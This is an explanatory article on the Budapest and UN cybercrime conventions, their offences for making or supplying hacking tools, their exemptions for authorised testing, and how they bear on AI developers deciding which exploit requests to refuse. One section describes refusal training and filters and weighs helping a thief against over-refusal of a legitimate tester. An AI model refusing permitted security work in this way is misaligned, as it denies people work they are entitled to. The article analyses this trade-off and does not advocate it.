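# Cybercrime treaties, dual-use hacking tools and what an AI should refuse

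## What are the two cybercrime treaties, and what have they to do with AI refusals?

Two international treaties require states to make it a crime to produce, supply or possess hacking tools with the intent that they be used for computer crime. Both exempt tools for authorised security testing. The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the European Union, opened the Convention on Cybercrime for signature in Budapest in 2001, and lawyers usually call it the Budapest Convention. The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime followed in 2024. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write hacking tools on request, so the companies that develop these systems have to decide which requests to refuse.

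In one such request, a user names a flaw in a widely used mail server, one that the manufacturer has already publicly described and fixed, and asks for a working program that uses it to break into a server whose owner hasn't installed the fix. The user might work for a security firm that a hospital has hired to try to break in, or might be a thief after the hospital's patient records. Both would use the same words, and the same program would work for either. Asking for a reason helps only a little, because the thief can also claim to have a contract with the hospital.

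The employee works in penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The tester and owner usually agree beforehand which machines the test covers and how long it will last. The tester then looks for flaws, tries them and reports which ones worked so that the owner can fix them. The program in the request is an exploit, meaning code or a procedure that uses a flaw in software to make it do something its owner did not allow. Testers want exploits that run, because a list of suspected flaws does not show which of them an attacker could use to get in. Many of a tester's tools are dual-use, meaning they are useful both for defending systems and for attacking them. For instance, an administrator or an intruder can use a password-guessing program to find staff accounts with weak passwords.

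### The four underlying offences

The treaties cover a hacking tool only if it is linked to one of four other crimes, the underlying offences. The table describes these in plain words, based on the texts in the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025) and the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025). Both treaties use nearly the same wording for the four offences.

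| Offence | Budapest article | UN article | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal access | 2 | 7 | Entering all or part of a computer system | Getting into a company's server through a software flaw |
| Illegal interception | 3 | 8 | Capturing non-public transmissions of data by technical means | Recording the traffic on an office network |
| Data interference | 4 | 9 | Damaging, deleting, altering or suppressing data | Planting a virus that wipes files |
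| System interference | 5 | 10 | Seriously hindering a system by feeding in or tampering with data | Flooding a website until it stops responding |

The explanatory report to the Budapest Convention clarifies the scope of some of the offences. It is not an authoritative interpretation, but it is the best record of what the drafters meant. Sending someone an e-mail is not access, and anyone who puts up a public website has consented to visits. Interception covers a confidential transmission even if the information in it is public. Data interference includes any act that cuts the rightful user off from data, such as locking a company's files until it pays a ransom. Each state decides how bad a hindrance must be to count as "serious" and may, for example, set a minimum amount of damage.

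A person commits any of the four offences only by acting intentionally and without right, meaning without permission, legal authority or a recognised legal justification. The Council of Europe commentary discusses security testing under each offence. Breaking into a system is not a crime if the owner has authorised it as a test, even if the test brings the system to a halt.

The tester and the thief can therefore run an identical exploit against the same server, and only the thief commits illegal access, because the tester has permission under a contract. That permission is not visible in the program or in a request for it. The tool offence, which both treaties title "misuse of devices", covers the earlier step of making, supplying or keeping the tool, and guilt depends on what the person intends.

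### Whom a criminal-law treaty binds

The duties in both treaties fall on states. Each of these offence articles in the Budapest Convention begins "Each Party shall adopt such legislative and other measures as may be necessary" and then describes the conduct that the state must make criminal "under its domestic law". The UN text uses the same wording, with "Each State Party" in place of "Each Party". A French prosecutor therefore charges someone with breaking into a server under the French penal code, not under Article 2 of the convention. The Budapest text requires states to include imprisonment among their "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" sanctions, but leaves the length of sentences to national parliaments.

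When Vietnam ratified the UN treaty, it declared the provisions "non-self-executing", a legal term for treaty rules that courts cannot apply until national law gives effect to them. The declaration appears in Verdragenbank's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, a page of the Dutch government's treaty database.

Neither treaty therefore binds a company, a user or a piece of software. Both require states to make companies liable for certain offences, but that duty also falls on the state. A developer whose model writes an exploit for a thief may have broken a national law, but it has not broken the Budapest Convention, which imposes no obligations on developers.

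National laws made under the same treaty can also differ widely. The Budapest drafters described their list of offences as a minimum that states may extend, and left the exact meaning of "intentionally" to national law. A state may also narrow its obligations by a reservation, a formal declaration that it will not apply part of the treaty. Azerbaijan, for example, has declared under the UN treaty that it will treat damaging data as a crime only if serious harm results. Both treaties let a state opt out of much of the tool offence.

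States accept these duties mainly so that they can cooperate. Countries often extradite a suspect, or collect evidence for a foreign court, only if the conduct is a crime in both places, a condition called double criminality. If two states have both criminalized the same conduct, a hacker in one who attacks a bank in the other will find it harder to avoid prosecution. The explanatory report adds that shared definitions of offences keep abuse from moving to the country with the weakest law.

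### Where the two treaties stand

The Budapest Convention began in November 1996, when the Council of Europe's committee on crime problems decided to set up a group of experts. The group negotiated from April 1997 to December 2000, and from April 2000 it published its drafts so that governments could consult interested parties. Canada, Japan, South Africa and the United States took part alongside the European members. According to the timeline in the Council of Europe's *Milestones*, the treaty entered into force on 1 July 2004, and in 2006 the United States became the first party from outside the organisation.

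The Council of Europe's *Joining the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) listed 82 parties to the treaty in July 2026. Ireland and South Africa had signed without ratifying, and 13 more countries had been invited to join. The total is probably a little higher now, because new members were due to deposit their papers at a ceremony on 14 October, according to the programme of the Council of Europe's *Octopus Conference 2026* (2026). By the Council of Europe's own count in *Benefits of acceding*, more than 164 countries have used the treaty as a guideline, checklist or model law.

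Russia, which has never joined the Budapest Convention, pushed for the UN treaty. Its early proposals alarmed civil society groups and large technology companies, but the final text is narrower. According to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion,’*, Russia wanted a treaty against extremism and subversion but got one about hacking and fraud, which it now plans to ratify with reservations.

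According to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), a committee of the General Assembly drafted the convention and approved it in August 2024, and the Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024. By the United Nations' count, 71 states and the European Union signed it at a ceremony in Hanoi on 25 and 26 October 2025.

The UN cybercrime convention had 79 signatures in July 2026, according to *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité*, the French version of the UN's official status sheet. Fourteen more states signed in September, including India, Indonesia, the Netherlands and Norway. Propp (2026) reported in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* that the total was 96 on 4 December 2026. The United States had not signed. The convention stays open for signature in New York until 31 December 2026.

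A state that signs the convention signals that it intends to join, and in the meantime general treaty law requires only that it avoid defeating the treaty's purpose. A state agrees to be bound when it ratifies, usually after a vote in parliament, and only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have done so. The convention enters into force 90 days after the fortieth ratification. A ratification by the European Union would not count in addition to those of its members. Until the convention is in force, it doesn't oblige any state, including the three that have ratified, to pass laws on hacking tools. Propp points out that national ratification is slow.

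The two treaties' memberships overlap in Europe and parts of Latin America, Africa and Asia. Overlap would matter most for AI between the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI developers, but they have neither treaty in common. The United States is a party to the Budapest Convention but has not signed the UN treaty, while China has signed only the UN treaty.

### How an AI comes to refuse, and why one might look to a treaty

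A refusal is when an AI system declines a request or is blocked from fulfilling it. This can happen in several ways, and the user often cannot tell which.

Training is the most basic way to make a model refuse requests. A developer first trains a language model to predict text, and at that stage the model will continue a request for an exploit about as readily as a request for a recipe. The developer then trains it further on sample requests paired with the desired answers, or has people or other models score its answers and reinforces the ones that score well. If refusals to write malicious programs score well, the model learns to tend towards refusing. Because the model is following a learned tendency rather than checking a list of banned topics, rewording a request can change the result, and a harmless question that resembles a forbidden one can trigger a refusal.

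Many developers add filters. A filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that checks the request, the answer or both, and stops the exchange when its estimate of the danger passes a threshold the developer has chosen. It can do this even when the main model would have answered. Developers can also forbid certain uses in their terms of service and suspend customers who break those terms. They can offer verified access, which gives fewer refusals to users who prove who they are and what work they do, so the same request may succeed from one account and fail from another.

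Somebody has decided which sample answers to reward, where to set the threshold and whose account to trust. No threshold will satisfy everyone for the mail-server request. If the filter checks only the words, and the tester and the thief use the same words, it must allow both requests or block both. Allowing both would help the thief, while blocking both would refuse the tester's legitimate request, which is called over-refusal, and might leave the hospital's server open to the next intruder.

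How to weigh those harms is a moral question. A human consultant answers it one client at a time, and can ask to see the contract and phone the hospital. A developer who writes a refusal rule answers it for millions of users, in every country where the product is sold, and those users had no part in the decision.

That is the main reason to look for a basis for refusals outside the company, and publicly agreed law is an obvious candidate. Governments negotiated these treaties, and the parties to the Budapest Convention have accepted its duties through their own constitutional procedures. A model's users live under many different criminal codes, and a treaty offers something like a common minimum. The subject also fits unusually well, because most computer-crime law is about the person who breaks in, while the tool offence is about the person who makes or hands over the means to do it. An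 AI system is in roughly that position when it writes an exploit for someone else.

An AI developer must obey the law of its own country, but that law does not settle what its AI should refuse. Criminal law defines what a company may be punished for. It rarely requires the company to answer a request, and a lawful answer can still do serious harm. The developer therefore has wide discretion over what to refuse, and a treaty might inform those choices without dictating them.

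A more serious difficulty is that criminal offences are written for courts, which decide after the event, with seized computers, messages and witnesses to show what the accused intended. A model has the text of a conversation and perhaps some facts about the account, and it has to answer within seconds, before anyone has used the tool. The Budapest drafters chose technology-neutral language so that their offences would cover later inventions, but they had in mind people trading tools on a kind of black market. Whether their definition can help decide the mail-server case depends on its exact terms, especially what it requires of the tool and of the person who supplies it.

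## What does the Budapest Convention's article on hacking tools make a crime?

Article 6 of the Budapest Convention requires states to punish people who make, supply, obtain or keep a hacking tool or a password. The person must act intentionally and without right, and must want someone to use the item for one of the four underlying offences. A program must also have been designed or adapted "primarily" for such an offence. A prosecutor can bring the charge even if nobody has used the item.

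The drafters gave their reasons in paragraphs 71 to 78 of the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001). Computer criminals often need tools, and their demand can create a black market. The drafters wanted to prohibit dangerous acts "at the source", before anyone attacks a system. They had models for this in the 1929 Geneva convention on counterfeit currency and in European rules of 1998 that protect paid services such as encrypted television. *Misuse of devices* (2015), a chapter of the textbook *Principles of Cybercrime*, notes that prosecutors could already charge some of this conduct under older crimes such as incitement or conspiracy to defraud, but says there is arguably a need for a crime aimed at the trade in tools.

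The Explanatory Report is not an authoritative interpretation, so a national court may read Article 6 differently, but governments still rely on the report. When the US State Department submitted the convention to the President in 2003, it described such reports as "fundamental bases for interpretation".

### Making, supplying and keeping

Article 6 covers "production, sale, procurement for use, import, distribution or otherwise making available", as well as possession. A programmer who writes an exploit produces it. Sending it to a friend is distribution, which the drafters defined as actively forwarding data to others. Uploading it to a public website makes it available, a phrase the drafters also meant to cover compiling links to such tools. Downloading a tool to run it is presumably procurement for use, since the drafters gave downloading as an example of procuring elsewhere in their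 explanatory report. Of these acts, only sale requires money to change hands.

Article 6 does not list running the tool, because anyone who runs it successfully against another person's system commits an underlying offence. The treaty requires states to punish attempts at interception, data interference and system interference, but not attempts at illegal access or at the tool offence itself. Article 6 therefore does not cover someone who starts writing a virus and gives up halfway.

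The ban on possession reaches furthest, since a person can keep a program for years without doing anything with it. The treaty lets each state set a minimum number of items a person must possess before becoming liable. The drafters explained that the number "goes directly to proving criminal intent". The United States, for example, requires fifteen or more "access devices", a term in its law that includes codes for getting into accounts. A minimum makes more sense for passwords than for programs, because having a hundred strangers' passwords is hard to explain innocently, while a thief needs only one copy of an exploit.

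### Programs and passwords

The article covers "a device, including a computer program", as well as passwords, access codes and similar data that open all or part of a computer system. The primary-design condition applies to programs and other devices but not to passwords, and it could hardly do so, because people create nearly all passwords for honest logins. Only permission and intent distinguish a bank clerk who has a password from a burglar who has the same one.

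The drafters gave viruses and programs "designed or adapted to gain access to computer systems" as examples. Taken alone, the quoted words would describe every exploit that a penetration tester writes. But the article itself refers to programs designed for committing an offence, and accessing a system with the owner's permission is not an offence. A court would therefore have to find a difference in design between two exploits that may be identical, as in the mail-server request.

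### How the drafters arrived at "primarily"

The drafters argued at length over how closely a program had to be tied to crime. The 2 October version of the Council of Europe's *Draft Convention on Cyber-crime* (2000) still had "specifically", "primarily" and "particularly" in brackets as alternatives.

One proposal would have covered only devices designed exclusively or specifically for committing offences, leaving out every dual-use tool. The drafters considered this too narrow. They foresaw "insurmountable difficulties of proof" that would have made the article unusable or confined it to rare cases. A seller of virus kits, for instance, would only have had to point to one plausible innocent use.

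The drafters also considered covering all devices, including ones that companies make and sell legally. A person's guilt would then have depended entirely on their intent. The drafters rejected this option too, noting that the law on counterfeiting money had not taken that approach either.

As what they called a reasonable compromise, the drafters limited Article 6 to devices that are "objectively designed, or adapted, primarily for the purpose of committing an offence". According to the Council of Europe commentary, "This alone will usually exclude dual-use devices." "Usually" implies that some dual-use tools will still be covered, and for those the outcome depends on the person's intent. Passwords have no design test, so the drafters relied on intent alone, an approach they had rejected for programs.

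### What does "primarily" measure?

Neither the treaty nor the report defines the word. A court could look at what the maker wanted the program for, what the program can do, how the maker advertised it, or what people use it for. These tests often lead to different conclusions.

*Cybercrime treaty targets hackers* (Sullivan, 2000) described a hard case, a program called nmap. It connects to a remote computer and reports which ports, the numbered channels through which programs accept connections, are open. Attackers often begin by looking for an open port, and administrators run the same check on their own machines. Jennifer Granick, a lawyer specialising in computer crime, told Sullivan that most hacking tools have two equal uses. If the uses are equal, neither is primary, and the program falls outside Article 6.

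A harder case comes from the emails in the CVE Editorial Board's *Status of CyberCrime treaty statement* (2000). The board advised on CVE, a public list of known software flaws that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. One member wrote of routinely using tools whose makers had created them for breaking in, to check systems in the member's care for vulnerabilities. The member was putting tools made for a criminal purpose to a legitimate use. The table compares this case with the port scanner and with an exploit that went the other way, from a tester to thieves.

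| What a court looks at | Port scanner written for administrators | Break-in tool written by criminals, reused by testers | Tester's exploit, copied by thieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's purpose | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Features | Unclear: it finds openings but does not enter | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| Marketing | Not covered if the instructions address administrators | Covered if the makers sold it on a criminal forum | No answer if the tester never advertised it |
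| Actual use | Unclear: both groups use it | Not covered if most users are testers | Covered if most users are thieves |

"Designed or adapted" refers to what somebody did in making or changing the program, which counts against judging it by what strangers later do with it. "Objectively" suggests that the maker's private thoughts cannot settle the matter. But the drafters also wrote that testing devices are acceptable because industry produces them "for legitimate purposes", which makes the maker's purpose relevant again. The most natural reading is probably that a court should ask what purpose a fair-minded outsider would infer from the program, its instructions and how its maker offered it to others.

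Features are still useful evidence on that reading, since a program that erases its traces and demands a ransom is unlikely to be a testing tool. But they are rarely conclusive on their own. The same board member pointed out that the command-line tools that ship with an operating system are enough to do "very bad things to most networks".

### What the guidance notes add

The convention's member countries meet in the Cybercrime Convention Committee, which publishes their common understanding of the treaty. The Council of Europe's *T-CY Guidance Notes* (2019) collect these readings, which do not bind courts. In 2013 the committee adopted notes on malware (harmful software such as viruses) and botnets (networks of computers that someone has infected and controls remotely).

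The committee said that all "botnets are devices as defined in Article 6", reasoning that people design or adapt them primarily to commit the underlying offences. This is an easy case because nobody can assemble a botnet without illegally accessing the computers in it. The committee added that Article 6 also covers the programs "used for the creation and operation of botnets". Because that phrase refers to use rather than design, which is the treaty's criterion, a literal reading would include an ordinary remote-support program if a criminal controlled infected machines with it. The treaty's wording does not support going that far.

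The malware note is slightly more cautious. It places malware under Article 6 because malware will "normally" be designed or adapted primarily for the underlying offences. The committee borrowed the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's definition of malware as software that someone inserts into a system to cause harm or to subvert it from the owner's intended use. Anything that fits this definition is already more or less a criminal tool, so concluding that Article 6 covers it adds little. The committee also advised lawmakers to focus on the objectives and effects of malware, because its forms change too fast to list in a statute. This advice works well for ransomware but not for the mail-server exploit, whose effect is the same whoever runs it. Neither note discusses penetration-testing tools.

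A third committee note, on identity theft, suggests that stolen identity information, including credit cards, may count as devices "designed and adapted" for crime. This stretches the article, since credit cards aren't designed for breaking into computers. The part of Article 6 on passwords and similar data fits stolen logins much better.

### Two kinds of intent

To be guilty, a person must commit the listed act intentionally. Somebody whose infected laptop passes on a virus unnoticed has not intentionally distributed it. The person must also intend that the item "be used" for an underlying offence, by themselves or someone else. According to the Council of Europe commentary, this second intent must be "specific (i.e. direct)", which means aiming at a result rather than knowing or suspecting that it may follow. The drafters added the requirement to avoid overcriminalisation where companies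 make and market devices for legitimate reasons.

Someone can know that an exploit will be used for break-ins without aiming at them. A researcher may publish one to persuade administrators to take a flaw seriously, while being quite sure that some thieves will copy it. A trader who sells exploits to anyone who pays, and takes care never to ask why, is less sympathetic, but the analysis is much the same because the trader's aim is money. To convict under Article 6, a prosecutor would have to show that the trader also wanted buyers to break into systems, perhaps by pointing to messages, the choice of customers or a share in the proceeds.

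In a footnote to the October draft, the drafters recommended that national definitions of "intentionally" not exclude *dolus eventualis* where possible. This is a term in continental law for foreseeing a harmful result and accepting it. The final report leaves the meaning of "intentionally" to national law. Its paragraph 76 requires direct intent only for the further aim, the criminal use of the tool. Since the treaty sets a minimum, a state may still punish people who only knew or suspected that the tool would be used for crime.

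The committee thought intent "should be readily provable" in botnet cases, but acknowledged that it might be difficult to prove in some spam cases.

### Objections in 2000 and the exemption for testing

Security professionals had little confidence in the intent requirement when the drafters first published their text in April 2000. In May, members of the CVE board from 26 of its 28 organisations voted to accept a joint statement of protest. *FINAL version of CyberCrime Treaty statement* (Snapp, 2000), a signed copy sent to the board's mailing list, argued that nobody can reliably distinguish software used in computer crime from software used for legitimate purposes, and that the two "are often identical". It also argued that the drafters should delete the part of Article 6 about programs, because the articles on intrusion and damage were already enough to deal with misuse.

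In June the head of the US Justice Department section responsible for the negotiations assured MITRE that the intent requirement protected testers. This persuaded MITRE to recommend dropping the statement, but the CVE Editorial Board archive shows that several board members remained unconvinced. Scott Blake, who had helped to start the protest, replied that the worry had always been misinterpretation, and that an official's assurance did nothing to prevent it. Another member thought intent was impossible to prove because most hacker tools already carried a label saying they were for educational purposes only.

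These are two separate objections, and the second is a complaint that the article is too weak. If intent is that hard to prove, honest testers are unlikely to be convicted, but so are criminals who add the right label. Blake's point is stronger. A tester with no criminal intent should win in court, but police may seize the tester's computers long before a court considers intent. The Global Internet Liberty Campaign's *Member Letter on Council of Europe Convention on Cyber-Crime* (October 2000) made a similar argument. The civil-liberties groups that signed it feared that such a vague article would give police an all-purpose reason to investigate people doing lawful work.

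One hacker at the Amsterdam meeting that Sullivan covered saw some merit in the drafters' position. This hacker compared an exploit to a loaded gun and thought that banning exploits might reduce break-ins. Blake, who was also there, complained that the negotiators had "basically just ignored us".

That changed within weeks. According to Reuters' *Cybercrime Treaty Draft* (2000), the negotiators had received more than 400 emails, and a Council of Europe official admitted surprise at "the violence of these comments". The next version of the Council of Europe's *Draft Convention on Cyber-crime* (2000), dated 19 November, renamed the article from "Illegal Devices" to "Misuse of Devices", settled on the word "primarily", and added a second paragraph that went into the treaty almost unchanged. Under that paragraph, nobody is liable if the act "is not for the purpose of committing an offence", such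 as "the authorised testing or protection of a computer system".

The paragraph adds almost nothing legally, because a person without a criminal purpose already lacks direct intent, and the drafters acknowledged that the words "without right" contained the same idea. It helps in practice because a parliament that copies Article 6 into national law will have the exemption in the text itself, not just in a commentary. The October draft also said that the commentary would place the burden of proving unlawfulness on the prosecution, but the final commentary on Article 6 does not mention this.

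The words "such as" before the example make authorised testing one instance of a wider exemption, which also covers a hobbyist who writes an exploit to learn from it and runs it only on machines at home. A hobbyist who plans to try it on strangers' servers and report the flaws is in a weaker position, because the plan is to enter systems without permission, even if the motive is admirable. Whether such entry counts as illegal access depends partly on national law, since states may limit that offence to people with a dishonest intent.

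In December the campaigners sent another letter, the Global Internet Liberty Campaign's *Member Letter on Council of Europe Convention on Cyber-Crime Version 24.2* (2000), which maintained their earlier objections.

### What a state can opt out of

The November draft also introduced, still in brackets, a right to opt out of most of the article. Under paragraph 3 of the final text, a state may make a reservation not to apply the tool offence, as long as the reservation does not cover "the sale, distribution or otherwise making available" of passwords and other access data. A state can therefore decline to punish anything involving hacking programs, as well as the production, import, procurement or possession of passwords. The CVE board members had asked the drafters to remove programs from the treaty, but the final text instead lets each government exclude them from its own offence.

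Andorra reserved the right not to apply the article to possessing devices or obtaining them for use, according to Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's treaty database. The US State Department proposed a reservation for tools meant for data interference or system interference, because US law did not directly criminalise possessing or distributing them. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Council of Europe Convention on Cybercrime* (2005) included that reservation in its recommendation to ratify. As a result, the treaty does not oblige the United States to punish someone merely for writing or selling a file-wiping virus, although it does cover tools for break-ins and interception. To require that a person hold several items, a country makes a separate declaration, which adjusts the offence without removing any of it.

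The treaty clearly lets states use a reservation to opt out of everything in the article except the duty to criminalise the supply of passwords and similar data, and paragraph 78 of the Explanatory Report confirms this. Some later accounts describe the compulsory part as larger than it is. The committee wrote in its notes on malware and botnets that states with reservations must still criminalise the sale and distribution of "devices" covered by the article. *Misuse of devices* also describes the opt-out without limiting the compulsory part to passwords.

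### One program, four people

Suppose a penetration tester writes a password-recovery program that tries a long list of common passwords against a login page and reports which ones work. The tester wrote it to find weak passwords on clients' mail servers, says so in the instructions, and posts it free on a public website. A blogger links to it. A hospital's administrator downloads it, and so does a thief who wants the hospital's patient records. All four live in a country that applies Article 6 in full.

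The tester deliberately produced the program and made it available. But the tester's purpose and instructions both indicate that it is for testing, so it probably fails the primary-design test, in which case the tester is not liable. If a court looked only at the program's features and decided otherwise, the tester would still not be liable, for lack of direct intent. Posting a program knowing that thieves may find it is not the same as wanting them to break in. The exemption in paragraph 2 leads to the same result.

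The blogger has also made the program available, because the drafters meant "making available" to cover links. The program's design protects the blogger, as it does the tester. So does the lack of direct intent, unless the post encourages readers to try the program on other people's accounts. The administrator has procured the program for use and possesses it, but wants it to check the hospital's own accounts with the hospital's authority. Even if the program were designed for crime, the administrator would not commit the offence, because they lack the required intent and are not acting "without right".

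Surprisingly, the thief does not commit the tool offence by downloading a program that nobody designed primarily for crime, because the drafters refused to let intent alone decide. This is so even though the thief meets the other requirements by procuring the program for use and possessing it, acting intentionally and without right, and directly intending a break-in.

Even with the design test, the thief would soon commit an offence. If the thief alters the program so that it hides its activity and forwards the passwords to a secret server, it becomes a program "adapted" primarily for crime, and possessing it with the same intent is the tool offence. If the thief runs the original against the hospital and a password works, the successful login is illegal access. The working password is access data, which the design test does not cover, so keeping it to log in again is also the tool offence.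 Selling it to a gang with the intent that they break in is an offence too, and no state may opt out of that part.

Now suppose the thief had first explained the plan to the tester, who handed over the program for a share of the proceeds. The tester would then have direct intent, but the program would still be one designed for testing. If the break-in went ahead, the more natural charge against the tester would be aiding illegal access, a separate crime under Article 11 that does not depend on what the program was designed to do.

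## How does the UN Convention differ, and does it protect security researchers?

Article 11 of the UN Convention is nearly a copy of Article 6 of the Budapest Convention. The tester, blogger, administrator and thief who handled the same password-recovery program would each get the same result under both treaties, and anyone who tests a system with its owner's permission commits no offence under either. The dispute is about good-faith security research, which means looking for flaws in order to have them fixed, with or without the owner's permission. The UN Convention doesn't protect researchers who work without permission, but it lets each state protect them.

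### Article 11 beside its 2001 model

The table compares the two articles, using the parallel texts in the Council of Europe's *Provisions of the draft UN treaty*.

| Element | Budapest Article 6 | UN Article 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Acts | Production, sale, procurement for use, import, distribution, otherwise making available | The same list, with "obtaining" added |
| Access data | "computer password, access code, or similar data" | "password, access credentials, electronic signature or similar data" |
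| Possession | A state may require several items | No such option |
| Design test for programs | "designed or adapted primarily" for an underlying offence | The same |
| Further intent | That the item be used for an underlying offence | The same |
| Exemption | Acts not for the purpose of an offence, "such as" authorised testing or protection | The same |
| Reservation | Everything except supplying access data | The same |

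The terms "obtaining" and "electronic signature" came from separate articles that delegates had been discussing on identity-related offences and the violation of personal information. According to the UN Ad Hoc Committee's *Explanatory notes on the Draft text of the convention* (2023), delegates merged some elements of those articles into the one on tools. They therefore probably included "obtaining" to target people who trick others into giving up their passwords.

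The additions of "obtaining" and "electronic signature" don't change much. Someone who obtains a stolen password in order to break in will normally also possess it, which was already an offence. "Obtaining" could matter in a state that opts out of punishing possession but keeps the rest of the article. An electronic signature seems to count only if it opens a computer system, because the article describes data "by which" someone can access one.

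Losing the option to require possession of several items could affect a country like the United States, which sets a minimum of fifteen access devices. But Article 11 allows a state to opt out of punishing possession altogether, so a state could presumably opt out only for small numbers of items.

A missing comma in an earlier draft could have widened the offence. The UN Ad Hoc Committee's *Further revised draft text of the convention* (2024), dated 6 February, referred to "a device, including a program designed or adapted primarily" for crime. Without a comma after "program", a prosecutor could have argued that only programs had to be designed or adapted primarily for crime, and that any other device was covered. The final text has the comma, as does the Budapest Convention.

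### No official commentary on the tool offence

The Budapest drafters wrote eight paragraphs of commentary on Article 6, but Article 11 of the UN Convention has nothing comparable. The UN Ad Hoc Committee discussed notes on how to read its treaty, but its *Interpretative notes on specific articles of the draft United Nations convention* (2024) cover only Articles 2 (definitions), 17 (money laundering), 23 (investigations) and 35 (international cooperation). The committee's chair also wrote explanatory notes on successive drafts, with help from the UN secretariat, but these were meant to help delegates follow the changes.

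In January 2026, UNODC's page on the convention offered a summary of the chapters, model documents for ratification and technical assistance. It did not mention a legislative guide, a handbook that shows parliaments how to turn a treaty into national law.

Lawyers will therefore probably rely on the 2001 Council of Europe commentary, which the chair's notes cite. This is reasonable, since Article 11 copies the Budapest Convention text that the commentary explains. But the requirement that intent be "direct" appears only in the commentary. Article 11 requires "the intent" that the tool be used "for the purpose of" an offence, which fits direct intent best. However, a judge in a country that never joined the Budapest Convention has no obligation to consult its commentary, and might decide that knowing about a buyer's plans is enough.

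The member states could settle such questions later. Once the UN Convention is in force, a Conference of the States Parties will review how countries apply it, and might publish guidance as the Budapest committee does. The Conference does not yet have rules of procedure. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, reported that governments failed to agree on them in January 2026, mainly because they disagreed about how non-governmental groups could participate. One proposal would restrict references to the situation in particular countries, which might prevent a researchers' group from raising a named government's prosecution of one of its members.

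The next formal session is in January 2027. Propp expects governments to consider negotiating a protocol, a supplementary treaty that could add crimes. According to the Global Initiative, an organisation that studies organised crime, talks on protocols have to wait until the rules of procedure are final.

### Why the exemption depends on four other articles

Suppose a security researcher hears that many hospitals have not installed the fix for the mail-server flaw. No hospital has hired this researcher. The researcher writes a program that enters each hospital's server through the flaw, reads the software version and leaves. The researcher then e-mails a warning to the administrator. The researcher's country has copied Articles 7 and 11 into its law without any of the optional conditions.

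The researcher intentionally enters each server without its owner's agreement. Unless national law provides some other justification, this is access without right, which is illegal under Article 7 however good the researcher's reason.

This also makes the researcher guilty of the tool offence, because the researcher designed the program primarily to enter servers without permission and directly intends to use it that way. The exemption in Article 11(2) applies only when the act "is not for the purpose of committing an offence" under Articles 7 to 10, and legally the researcher's purpose is to commit one. The researcher is guilty as soon as the program is finished, before it has accessed any hospital's server.

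The exemption is therefore circular, because it protects a person who makes a tool only if the planned use is already lawful. It covers a penetration tester because the client's permission makes the access lawful. It does not cover the researcher, who has no permission, even if their motives are good.

A lot of research avoids this problem because it never touches anyone else's system. A researcher who attacks only a copy of the mail-server software on a laptop is as safe as a hobbyist experimenting at home, and may publish the exploit as long as the aim is not to help people break in. The circularity matters when the research needs someone else's live system, such as a website, an online service or the systems in the hospital survey.

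### What a state may add, and what it must

Under the UN Convention, states can protect the hospital researcher in several ways but do not have to use any of them. Under each of Articles 7, 8 and 9, a state "may require" a further condition before the conduct is a crime.

Under Article 7(2), a state may limit the offence of illegal access to people who get past security measures, or to systems that are connected to other systems. Neither limit would help the researcher, who broke through a security measure to enter a connected server. A state may also require "the intent of obtaining electronic data or other dishonest or criminal intent". The word "dishonest" would help, but the wording also covers the researcher's intent to read a version number, which is electronic data. To protect researchers, a parliament would do better to require dishonesty and leave out the words about obtaining data.

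Article 8(2) of the UN Convention lets states require dishonest or criminal intent for illegal interception. This could protect someone who records network traffic to find out whether a service sends passwords unencrypted. Article 9(2) lets states punish data interference only when it causes serious harm, which would excuse a researcher who leaves a harmless test file on a server. States must make a formal reservation to adopt that condition under the Budapest Convention, so adopting it is slightly easier under the UN Convention.

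Article 10, on system interference, has no optional condition, but it covers only intentional "serious hindering". The hospital researcher would not commit this offence, because the program leaves each server running normally.

"Criminal" was a late addition to the intent options. In the chair's 2023 count, 37 states favoured "dishonest" and two favoured "criminal". Delegates later accepted "dishonest or criminal" as a compromise because legal systems use different terms. The extra word is a drawback for researchers, because a prosecutor could argue that intending to enter a system without permission is itself a criminal intent, and the condition would then give them no extra protection.

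Narrowing Article 7 also narrows the tool offence in Article 11, which refers to offences that a state has "established in accordance with" Articles 7 to 10. If national law punishes only dishonest access, the honest researcher's survey is not an offence, so a program written for it is not a tool for committing one. A parliament can therefore fix the circularity without changing the tool offence. It could also use the reservation in Article 11(3) to leave hacking programs out of its tool offence, but the researcher would still be liable for the access.

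A court might also find that the researcher was not acting "without right". The chair took this view in the UN Ad Hoc Committee's *Explanatory notes on the Revised draft text of the convention* (January 2024), after delegates had discussed ethical hackers. The chair read the phrase as taking in all defences and justifications in national law, written or unwritten, including consent, necessity and self-defence. The chair also included cases where the interest in protecting a system's security outweighs the owner's interest in keeping it closed, and described anything the owner authorises as "always legitimate". The chair added that, under human rights law, any restriction on testing or on reporting flaws must be necessary and proportionate.

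This is the best answer in the official record to the circularity. If the security interest outweighs the owner's, the access is lawful and so is the tool. But the defences come from national law, so a country that doesn't recognise an overriding security interest can still convict the researcher. The researcher would also have to persuade a court after being charged. The chair was discussing people who provide "authorised penetration testing and vulnerability reporting", which leaves out many of the people whose protection is in dispute.

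### What Article 53 offers researchers

The UN Convention mentions security researchers once, in a provision that has no counterpart in the Budapest text. Article 53 is about preventing cybercrime. In the final text published by the Council of the European Union, it lists thirteen measures, such as public education and helping convicted offenders return to society. The measure in paragraph 3(e) is:

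- "Recognizing the contributions of the legitimate activities of security researchers", when they intend "solely" to improve the security of service providers' products, services and customers.

Article 53 does not require states to protect researchers. Its list begins "Preventive measures may include", so a state that ignores them does not break the treaty. A state that acts on the provision only has to recognise researchers' contributions, which it could do by giving an award. The text does not mention criminal liability. It also covers only "legitimate" activities, to the extent permitted by domestic law and under the conditions that law sets, so it does not make the hospital survey legitimate in a country where the survey is a crime.

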